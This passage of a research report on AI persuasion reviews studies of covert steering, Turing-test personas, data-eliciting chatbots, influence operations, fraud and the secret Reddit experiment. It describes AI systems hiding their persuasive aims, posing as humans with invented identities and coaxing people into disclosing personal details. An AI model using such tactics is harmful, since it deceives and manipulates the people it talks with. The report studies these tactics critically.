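| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 64% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 79% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 44% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 83% |

With the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without it. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA. Judges still could not reliably identify the person in the 15-minute games, which had nearly three times as many messages.

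A machine can seem more human than a person does because judges compare both with their own idea of how people and chatbots write. The persona made GPT-4.5 write in a way that few people expect from an AI, while the human witnesses had no instructions to play a character. Jones and Bergen suggest that the witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also pretended to be shy teenagers who use slang.

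Judges who knew more about language models or frequently used chatbots were not more accurate. Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and experiences. The few who typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its instructions were right more often, although they may have been better judges anyway. Students judging other students were also more accurate than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about things that only people at their university would know.

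Passing as human may also make an agent less persuasive. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters, or about 50 words, and delayed the machines' replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues set similar limits in the expert-human experiments, the models seemed more human but were no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. An operator might therefore have to choose between an agent that passes as a person and one that makes as many claims as possible.

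Convincing a stranger in a 15-minute chat is also easier than imitating someone the judge knows. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one researcher's messages to build a system that imitated that person. The researcher's friends and colleagues then chatted for up to ten minutes with two partners who both claimed to be the researcher. They chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and the system over another friend doing an impression in 7 of 10. Both results are compatible with guessing, so they do not show that the system is as convincing as the real person or better than a friend. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which imitations failed with acquaintances but did much better with strangers.

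As of early 2026, speech was harder to fake than text. None of the spoken-conversation systems tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed a Turing test. Synthetic voices reading human-like scripts did better than most of the systems, so artificial voices were only part of the problem. The systems also had trouble understanding speech and responding as a person would.

All of these judges knew that they might be talking to a machine and were looking for signs of one. Someone in an ordinary online discussion has less reason to check, so these success rates may overestimate how often people would notice. (A later section covers false identities on Reddit and in fraud.)

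### Does it matter whether people think they are talking to an AI?

An agent that passes as human might be more persuasive, since people might trust a person more. To test this, researchers have to keep the messages the same and change only what people believe about their source. Comparing real humans with real models can't isolate the effect of that belief, because the two also write differently.

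Tomaino and Jung used nearly this design in the experiments on everyday opinions described earlier. A language model wrote every reply, but people who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

Participants in the pilot studies gave two main reasons for thinking that an AI is hard to persuade. Some said that it can't really hold an opinion, and others said that its position is programmed and fixed. Objecting to an AI may therefore seem pointless, whereas a friend who says that evening is the best time to exercise might change their mind.

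In these experiments, people were right that their partner's position was fixed, because the model had instructions to argue one side. But looking for a counterargument helps people test a claim even when it can't change the other side's position. People who skip this step because the model won't change its position lose some of their protection against bad arguments.

The experiments give good evidence that the label itself had an effect, because everyone talked to the same kind of model. It is less certain that the label worked by making people argue less. People who find an argument convincing have less reason to object to it, so less arguing could be partly a result of being persuaded. Researchers could test this directly by asking some participants to write down objections before giving their final opinion. If less arguing explains the effect, this should shrink the difference between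 the two labels.

People may also argue with an AI when they care more about the subject. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) discusses conversations between believers in conspiracy theories and a chatbot called DebunkBot. The people most committed to a theory often resisted, some because of what they thought the chatbot was like. One told it that it interpreted everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Others thought it believed whatever it read or trusted official sources too easily.

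These people treated the chatbot as a naive person and dismissed it for that reason. Wardle and colleagues argue that people's ideas about AI can make them more or less willing to accept a chatbot's answers. Someone who imagines that a chatbot draws on all available knowledge may defer to it, while someone who sees it as a company's mouthpiece may reject the same answer. Measuring only the average effect of the label "AI" could miss both reactions.

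Older experiments by Shi and colleagues, cited by Genç and colleagues, also point the other way, since chatbots that people perceived as human raised more donations. Those chatbots used predefined persuasive strategies, and they asked people to give to charity rather than to form a view on exercise. People may feel obliged by a request from another person but not by one from a machine, so an apparently human partner could plausibly be better at getting donations even if a declared AI is better at changing opinions.

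### Why disclosure need not weaken persuasion

Some experiments in earlier sections also suggest that disclosure often makes little difference. These include the personality-matched advertisements and the American election chatbot, which persuaded voters who knew its aim. The clearest exception is that Spanish-speaking women gave less when they thought an AI had written a charity advertisement. But they had formed that belief themselves, so other differences between the women who believed it and those who didn't might explain the gap.

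A chatbot can remain just as persuasive when it is labelled as AI, because the label doesn't refute its arguments. If the council's chatbot gives the shopkeeper passenger counts from a similar street, the counts are equally relevant whether a person or a machine typed them. Wardle and colleagues point out that social cues such as warmth and quick replies can also work on people who know their partner is artificial.

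Disclosure still matters for honesty, even if the shopkeeper ends up with the same opinion. A chatbot that pretends to be a neighbouring trader gives her a false reason to support the bus lane, namely that someone in her position already does. If she knows it is a chatbot, she can judge the passenger counts on their own, decide how much to tell it, and ask for a person if she wants one.

For the same reason, an AI label is poor evidence that people are safe from influence. If Tomaino's results hold for political questions, telling people they are talking to an AI could make them less likely to challenge it. An honest operator would then have little to lose by disclosing this, and a council that wanted residents to think critically would have to do more than add a label.

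The shopkeeper also can't learn from the label "You are chatting with an AI" that the council has instructed the chatbot to argue for the bus lane. She might take the chatbot for a neutral information service. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models had instructions to hide their persuasive aim, and an AI label alone would not have revealed it. Telling the shopkeeper about the chatbot's aim would give her a specific reason to look for missing arguments, so it might affect persuasion differently from telling her that it is an AI.

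## Can an agent steer an ordinary conversation to a chosen or sensitive topic?

In most of the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers chose the subject, so the agent could start arguing at once. In everyday use, the shopkeeper might open the council's chatbot only to ask when the bin lorry comes. If the chatbot had been told to promote the bus lane, it would first have to change the subject without annoying her. Models can bring up almost any topic, but ordinary conversations rarely give them an opening to do it smoothly. In an eight-week experiment, an assistant that waited for such openings hardly changed people's opinions. Getting people to reveal personal details was much easier.

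### Why changing the subject is hard

Researchers studied this problem before today's chatbots existed, under the name target-guided dialogue. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation*, gave an agent a target word that its partner did not know, such as "dance", and let the conversation start on any topic. The agent succeeded once either side mentioned the target or a similar word. Each reply had to follow naturally from the last message, and the conversation as a whole had to move towards the target. *Dynamic Knowledge Routing Network For Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (2020) describes a trade-off between these two aims.

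Suppose a chatbot with the target "bus lane" is talking to someone who is baking bread. It could take several routes:

| Route | Topics of the chatbot's replies |
|---|---|
| Fast | bread → bus lane |
| Slow | bread → flour → ovens → cakes → biscuits |
| In between | bread → the Saturday market → getting to the market → bus lane |

The fast route reaches buses immediately, but the sudden change of subject will confuse the baker. The slow route sounds natural at every step, but it may never reach buses, because the most natural reply to a message about baking is usually more about baking.

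The steps in between depend on her cooperation, since she may prefer to talk about the cheese stall. If she has a 70% chance of taking up the new topic at each of the three steps, they end up discussing the bus lane only about 34% of the time (0.7³).

Tang and colleagues programmed their agent to take the middle route. Their software represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar contexts, and compared these lists to measure how close each word was to the target. The agent could move only to words closer to the target than the current one. If the target was "dance", it could move from "basketball" (0.47) to "party" (0.62) but not to "sport", which was no closer than "basketball". Among the permitted words, it chose the one most likely to come next in an ordinary chat.

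In 500 simulated conversations with a limit of eight replies, the best version of the steering agent reached its target 75% of the time, compared with 9.8% for a chat system that did not steer. In 50 test conversations with people, the rates were 76% and 18%. People also rated the steering agent's transitions as slightly smoother than the ordinary system's (3.40 versus 3.26 out of 5).

The trade-off may be hidden here only because chat systems in 2019 often changed the subject for no reason, so another abrupt change didn't stand out. In one conversation with the target word "listen", a person said they played a lot of sports, and the agent asked what kind of music and recommended classical.

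Newer models reach the target more reliably. In *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging*, Li, Li and Kong (2026) tested several models on conversations that should end in a set target, such as a music recommendation. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights, given only written instructions, missed the target 3.8% of the time. A fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights missed it 40.3% of the time, and a much smaller system that Li and colleagues designed for the task missed it 19.8% of the time.

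Li and colleagues conclude that the large model forced the conversation to the target, because of a sharp drop in scores that compare its replies with those in the original conversations. But the fine-tuned models were trained on similar conversations, so they would match the originals better even if the large model's replies were just as smooth.

Agents also steer conversations better when they have a specific target. *ProactiveEval* (2025) reports that scores for guiding a conversation fell by about 26% for a small Qwen model and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the models had no explicit target. An instruction to bring up the bus lane should therefore work better than one to make residents feel good about the council. But an agent can succeed in these tests by reaching a topic without changing anyone's mind about it.

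### Grok and South Africa

The best-known case of a chatbot changing the subject occurred on 14 May 2025, when Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics and Grok answering, then discussing attacks on white farmers. According to Newsday (2025), Grok did the same when people asked about video games and the return of the HBO name. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) calls Grok's claims misleading and says fact-checkers and others have frequently debunked similar claims by Donald Trump and Elon Musk.

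xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. CNBC Africa reports that the company promised to start publishing its system prompts, so that the public could review changes.

Grok steered quickly to the topic every time, and users noticed within the day. Because the replies were public, the pattern was easier to spot: people could post screenshots and see that others had received the same strange answers. In private chats, each person would have seen one odd reply and might have taken it for an ordinary error.

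The episode shows that a single edit can push a topic into many unrelated conversations. It provides little evidence about whether this persuades people, since the news reports included no measurements of opinion. It is also a poor guide to how often chatbots steer their users, because a subtler edit might not have been reported.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested the subtler kind of steering. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot platform, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had web search, voice and image features like those of commercial assistants. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email.

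Velez and colleagues wanted to test an assistant that people already knew, since familiarity might make it more persuasive than the unfamiliar ones in most experiments. So participants first used the platform for four weeks, doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. Those who already used another assistant could bring a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the platform rose slightly over that period, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

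In August 2026, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It could do so at most once per conversation, and briefly.
- Another 1,106 people used the assistant without this instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

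This lasted eight weeks, and every participant earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits conversations about jobs, money and AI. Other political topics would have fit fewer conversations. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday matters of money and work.

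Even so, the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up UBI, and mentioned it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations overall. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. They estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

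Arguments for universal basic income (UBI) were easier to fit into conversations than arguments against it. The assistant reached 65% of the people it was supposed to win over to UBI and 56% of those it was supposed to turn against it. When it argued against UBI, it often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

The table compares the covert group and the overt conversation with people who received neither:

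| Measure | Eight weeks of covert steering | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Seemed to be trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Seemed biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The overt conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert steering. The covert effect is also less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069. It is statistically significant because Velez and colleagues had preregistered a test for change in one direction only. The one-point change in votes could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building.

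### Why low exposure is only part of the explanation

Many people in the covert group never saw an argument about UBI, and the 0.034 is an average that includes them. They can't have changed their minds because of arguments they never read, so the effect must come from the people the assistant did reach. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is less than 60 because some replies mentioned UBI without arguing that side.) The average effect on those people is therefore:

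0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

Velez and colleagues report 0.068, presumably because they used unrounded figures. If the assistant had reached everyone, and the others had responded similarly, the effect would have doubled. But the overt conversation's effect was 0.36, so doubling would have closed only about a tenth of the gap.

The calculation assumes that the instruction affected people only when the assistant argued its side. If the half-hearted mentions also persuaded some people, the true effect of a proper argument would be smaller than 0.067.

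The arguments were also much weaker. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. If persuasion rose in proportion to word count, 54 words would produce an effect of about 0.09, not far from 0.067. However, the people the assistant reached had 2.7 such conversations on average, which would give about 0.25 by the same rule.

The effect in the covert group may have been smaller partly because it had time to fade. People in the overt group rated UBI straight after their conversation, while someone in the covert group might have read an argument a month before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the effect after the same adjustment was 0.14, twice that in the whole group but only two-fifths of 0.36. This comparison was not part of the original plan, and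 people who discussed money or work that day may differ from the rest.

A passing remark also leaves out most of what happens in a persuasive conversation. The shopkeeper who asks about parking and reads one sentence in favour of the bus lane has no reason to raise her objections, so the chatbot cannot answer them. A remark that short has room for only one or two claims, and the earlier experiments linked more claims to more persuasion.

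Velez and colleagues offer another reason to think exposure was not the main problem. They predicted who would provide the most openings for persuasion by replaying people's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction added. The top third went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third did not change their views more.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of about 0.03 between the thirds. The covert group had about 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, so if each contributed equally to the 0.034, one more would add only about 0.03.

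A pilot study makes it less likely that the assistant was bad at covert persuasion. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. It had a hidden instruction to argue that social media are good for mental health with half of them, and to give a balanced account with the other half. Arguing for social media moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced account did. The difference was about 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine. A hidden instruction can therefore shift attitudes when researchers ensure that people spend a whole conversation on the topic.

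### What users noticed

People in the covert group were more likely to find the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, even though it rarely mentioned UBI. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. These differences are small, at 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and only just statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

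Participants' behavior changed less than their stated intentions. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the platform about as much. But participants were paid to use it, while users of a commercial chatbot could switch to a rival without losing money.

Covert steering aroused far less suspicion than the overt conversation, but it also persuaded far less. People's sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them rose by 0.13 units in the covert conversation and 1.55 in the overt one, while their attitudes shifted by 0.034 and 0.36 units. In both cases, suspicion rose by about 4 units for each unit of attitude change. The estimates are too rough for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that covert steering persuaded people more for the same amount of suspicion.

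The experiment doesn't show how much a company could achieve by raising its topic more often or arguing at greater length. Velez and colleagues kept their instruction restrained because they wanted the assistant to stay unnoticed, and they used only a system prompt, without fine-tuning a model to be persuasive. An agent that slanted its choice of sources, or favored the same side on hundreds of topics, would have many more opportunities to influence users than one promoting a single policy, but it would also produce more evidence for an outside audit to find.

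Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Opinions on UBI should shift easily, and the payments and suggested topics created extra openings. But people knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

### When the user brings up the topic

An agent doesn't need to steer the conversation if people raise the topic themselves. A visitor to the council's page about changes to the high street, for example, will probably ask about the bus lane. But elections are still a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in nearly 6%.

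Shopping is different, because the customer starts by asking for a product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The last column of the table gives the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias:

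| How people found their book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot had about half as much influence when it hid its aim, measured by how far the rate of choosing sponsored books rose above 20%. But people still chose those books twice as often as they would have by chance, and only 14.6% of them reported any bias.

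The contrast with the UBI experiment fits the idea that covert influence works better when the conversation is already about the topic. But the book choices also mattered less to people. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the chosen book, roughly two-thirds took the dollar. Someone with no strong preference between two novels is easier to influence than someone with a view on taxes and welfare, even if the chatbot says the same amount about each.

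### Getting people to talk about themselves

An agent can fit a question about the user into most conversations, but it can rarely fit in an argument about universal basic income. If a shopkeeper asks how to cut her energy bills, a chatbot can reasonably ask how large her shop is, and could then ask who else lives at her address. An agent trying to collect personal information therefore doesn't have to wait weeks for a chance to ask.

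People also reveal a lot without being asked such questions. Participants in the interviews reported by *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgement. These conversations are less private than they feel. They lack the legal protection of medical records, courts can demand them, and a company's terms may allow it to share them or use them for training.

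*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises an earlier survey with usable answers from 277 chatbot users. They said they commonly shared details about their work and education, but rarely their religion, political views, criminal record or passwords. These self-reports leave out anything people revealed without noticing.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot can get people to disclose more. The study randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots running on Llama 3 and Mistral models. Three were ordinary, and nine had instructions to collect personal information. Of these nine, three asked bluntly, three combined their questions with useful answers, and three were warm and supportive. Participants could talk about anything. They learned the study's full purpose only afterwards, when they could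 withdraw their data.

All three kinds of chatbot designed to collect personal information obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary ones, which rarely asked for any. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They gave more sensitive information, such as health conditions and income, less often.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a voluntary form, promising people a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the collecting chatbots. Only 6% filled in everything on the form, while over 80% responded to every request from a chatbot. This may be because leaving a box empty is easier than ignoring a direct question in a conversation, which feels rude.

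The blunter chatbots learned less than the amount of information they collected suggests, because some of it was false. Forty-one people admitted to giving false details that the researchers could check against the recruitment website's records, and the details were false in 40 cases. Of these 40 people, 33 had talked to a blunt chatbot or one that offered useful answers, 4 to a warm one and 3 to an ordinary one.

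Zhan and colleagues call the warm approach the most effective, although it collected significantly less information than the other two. That makes sense only if effectiveness includes how truthful and unsuspecting people were. Participants judged the warm chatbots a smaller privacy risk than the other chatbots that collected information, and trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones.

People's sense of risk therefore poorly reflected what the chatbot was doing. The three kinds of chatbot that collected personal information asked for it about equally often, but people felt that the warm ones asked for less and had better reasons. A persuader's friendliness did little to change opinions in the expert-human experiments. It seems to matter more when the aim is to make someone feel safe enough to answer truthfully.

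Relevance mattered here, as it does in target-guided dialogue. People expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the blunt chatbots, 19% with those that offered useful answers, and none with the warm ones. One participant had been talking about siblings when the chatbot suddenly asked for contact details, which felt "odd". Another wanted advice on changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and age. The warm chatbots kept their questions closer to what people were already discussing.

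The participants may have been unusually open because they had agreed to take part in a university study and were paid for it. They also talked to models that are now old. The largest model collected the most information. Participants noticed that it asked for too much, sometimes with several questions in a row, but they did not rate it as a greater privacy risk than the smaller models.

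## Are such agents used outside experiments, and with what effect?

People already use language models to influence others in covert political campaigns, texts to voters and romance fraud. Often the model only writes short posts or translates for a human, so few of these uses involve a full persuasive dialogue agent. Evidence of their effects is even scarcer. Political uses have shown little effect so far. Fraud seems to make money, but nobody knows how much of it depends on AI. The strongest claim about persuasion comes from a secret experiment on Reddit whose results the researchers decided not to publish.

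### Covert political accounts

Much of the evidence about covert campaigns comes from the companies whose models the operators use. OpenAI can see what the owner of a suspicious ChatGPT account asked for, and then look for the results on social media. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but these include scammers and hackers as well as political operators.

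The table shows four political cases. The first two come from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and the others from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026):

| Campaign | What operators made with ChatGPT | What they deployed | Effect shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against American data centres (China) | Comments and images from invented Americans | Probably fake accounts, mainly on X | Little or no engagement with most posts |
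| Against American tariffs and technology policy (China) | Short comments and cartoons | Probably fake accounts on X | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Rybar network (Russia) | Posts, translations and batches of comments | Accounts on X and Telegram, many with no open link to Rybar | Tens of thousands of views for some posts, almost none for others |
| "Cyber special operations" (China) | Edited status reports | Thousands of fake accounts and at least hundreds of staff | No measure of changed opinions |

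OpenAI rates the first two campaigns with the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. It put both in the lowest category, which covers activity on one platform with no sign of spreading. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind scored above 2 on the six-point scale. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

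Rybar posts from the same batch got very different numbers of views, and OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably one of the main reasons. If so, a better model would not have helped the unpopular accounts much. View counts don't show whether readers changed their opinions, so even the widely viewed posts may have persuaded nobody.

These campaigns also provide little evidence about persuasive conversation, because the operators mostly posted comments without following up. The closest thing to a targeted approach was in the data centre campaign, whose operators used ChatGPT to write to a YouTuber as invented immigrants, students and mothers. They wanted a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to criticise the country. OpenAI describes this as an apparently new tactic but reports no result from it.

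### Chatbots that text voters

Election campaigns have come closer to using real persuasive agents. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train chatbots to sound like a candidate and to text with thousands of voters at once. In almost all cases, a person writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026.

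Some of these chatbots have purposes other than changing minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that his campaign used them to help people feel "seen and listened to" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). The chatbots also record what voters care about, and campaigns can use this information in later messages.

Most voters ignore them. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another company in this business, told NPR that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. His company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Tadepalli cites a lower reply rate from CBS News for one campaign, in which 1.7% of the voters contacted replied and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about 170 to 340 of every 100,000 contacted.

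The difference between 1.7% and 5–10% may come from the voters, the messages or how each source counts replies. Santalucia also sells the product. These figures measure attention rather than persuasion. Someone who texts for an hour may already support the candidate, or may be trying to make the chatbot say something embarrassing.

To find out whether the conversations gained any votes, a campaign would need a control group, such as a randomly chosen part of its contact list that it doesn't text.

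### Romance and investment fraud

In romance fraud, a criminal pretends to be a romantic partner to get money, often through a fake investment. The work consists largely of text conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of it a language model could do. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in or around the industry, mainly in Southeast Asia. Most of the workers they interviewed were survivors of human trafficking.

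The interviews indicate that language models are already widely used, for example for translation. Gressel and colleagues also report that 87% of the labour consists of routine conversation that a model could take over. This figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of staff made contact with victims and built trust, while managers handled the money. It doesn't measure how much of the work there has already been automated.

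They then compared a language model with human correspondents in a blinded experiment. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with one of each, believing that both were people. Participants trusted the model more (p = 0.007), and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% who complied with the human's.

The design has two strengths. Each participant rated both partners, so differences between trusting and suspicious people matter less. Participants also weren't looking for a machine, unlike the judges in a Turing test. But with 22 participants, those percentages represent about ten people and four, so a few different decisions would have changed the result a lot. The result also depends on how good the human correspondents were. The experiment tested how trust is built, and complying with a researcher's request is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

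OpenAI's case studies describe real operations that combine people and models. One, a scam it calls "Date Bait", was very likely based in Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men with a fake dating agency. An automated chatbot handled the first contact, and staff using ChatGPT took over later. OpenAI infers from the fraudsters' ChatGPT prompts that they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify this. Targeted advertisements seem to have been an important reason people responded, so the chatbot's contribution to the takings is unknown.

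A second operation pretended to be law firms that recover money for victims of earlier fraud. Its members used ChatGPT most often to translate messages. A model can therefore help fraudsters without being especially persuasive, by letting them deal with victims in languages they don't speak. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms have publicly warned about the scheme.

The total amount stolen would not measure AI's contribution, because this kind of fraud was already a very large business that relied on human labour. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that, over four years, criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams.

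### The secret experiment on Reddit

The most direct test of covert persuasion outside a laboratory took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members. People post opinions there for others to challenge, and can award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich used deltas to measure how persuasive AI-written comments were, without telling the forum's members or moderators.

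The Decoder reports that their accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, roughly one for every 13 comments. The researchers claimed that this made the AI three to six times more persuasive than human commenters, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

Some comments used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). These comments were deceptive by the definitions at the start of this report, however good their arguments were. A reader might reasonably give extra weight to someone's experience of a crime, but here the experience was invented.

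Members learned about the experiment when the moderators announced it in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the lack of informed consent as one of the main objections. The moderators also disputed that the research was new or necessary, pointing out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it.

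The university initially defended its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post (Ho, 2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the wider project the year before. The project was about using AI to reduce polarisation, and one of its four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The university also promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such research. The researchers chose not to publish their results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

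The researchers have not published a paper, so outsiders have had no full account of the method, including how the human comments used for comparison were chosen. The forum is also an unusually easy place to persuade people, because its members ask for counterarguments and the rules encourage them to say when one works. Members can award a delta for a good point without switching sides.

Linch nevertheless thinks the result may show that laboratory tests underestimate models. In OpenAI's test, paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers from the forum. In the live experiment, GPT-4o reached the 98th percentile. But either of two differences between the tests might account for the gap. The paid raters judged the quality of an argument, whereas people in the live experiment credited it with changing their own view. The live comments could also include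 false life stories.

### Why effects may shrink outside the laboratory

If models persuade better than professional canvassers, their influence should be easier to find. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli similarly argues that people in experiments have agreed to read long messages and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. He adds that their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their views strongly, which is possible, though many may have wanted the payment.

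The response to campaign texts supports the point about attention, as does a figure in Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in the journal *Science*. It reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

A second reason is that voters hear from many other sources. *Don't panic yet*, an essay on AI and elections, cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. The essay also describes a study that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had a real but very small effect on turnout.

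The canvassers in the expert-human experiments changed opinions in paid online conversations, but real campaigns that send people to voters' doors often struggle to show any effect on votes. Human persuasion also weakens between the laboratory and an election, so a similar drop for AI would not mean that the experiments had exaggerated its advantage over people. Part of the drop must come from the change of subject, because the experiments covered policies and most voters have firmer views on parties.

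Chen and colleagues estimated in an earlier study that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching them, would cost $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. The study also found that traditional methods are currently easier to use on a large scale, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of people who reply. Suppose a text costs 3 cents, which is an invented price:

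cost per vote = cost per text ÷ (share who reply × share of those persuaded)

At the 1.7% reply rate, each reply costs about $1.76. If replies gained votes as often as the pro-Harris chatbot did in the American election experiment (2.1 points), each vote would cost about $84 (0.03 ÷ (0.017 × 0.021)). If only people who stayed for an hour could be persuaded, the cost would be between $420 and $840. The AI's writing costs almost nothing in either case, so making it cheaper wouldn't help.

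Linch gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, and guesses that current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than this report does, including building relationships and winning attention, so the estimate doesn't conflict with the finding that models beat professionals once a conversation has begun.

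### Would anyone notice if it worked?

The main reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that successful covert influence is hard to see. Tadepalli doubts that an obviously automated social media account has ever changed anyone's mind, but people notice only the accounts that look automated. On r/ChangeMyView, the AI accounts operated for about four months before the moderators told members about them.

OpenAI's reports are similarly limited because they cover only operators who used its models and whom it caught. The company learned about the Chinese "cyber special operations" partly by chance, because someone involved used ChatGPT to edit status reports. The operation itself relied on models that its staff ran on their own computers. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators apparently went ahead without it.

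Legal uses can also be hard to see. Companies that sell campaign chatbots told NPR that their clients prefer not to disclose that they use them, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters would react. In an ordinary chat, influence might be just a passing remark. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist quoted by Science News, imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

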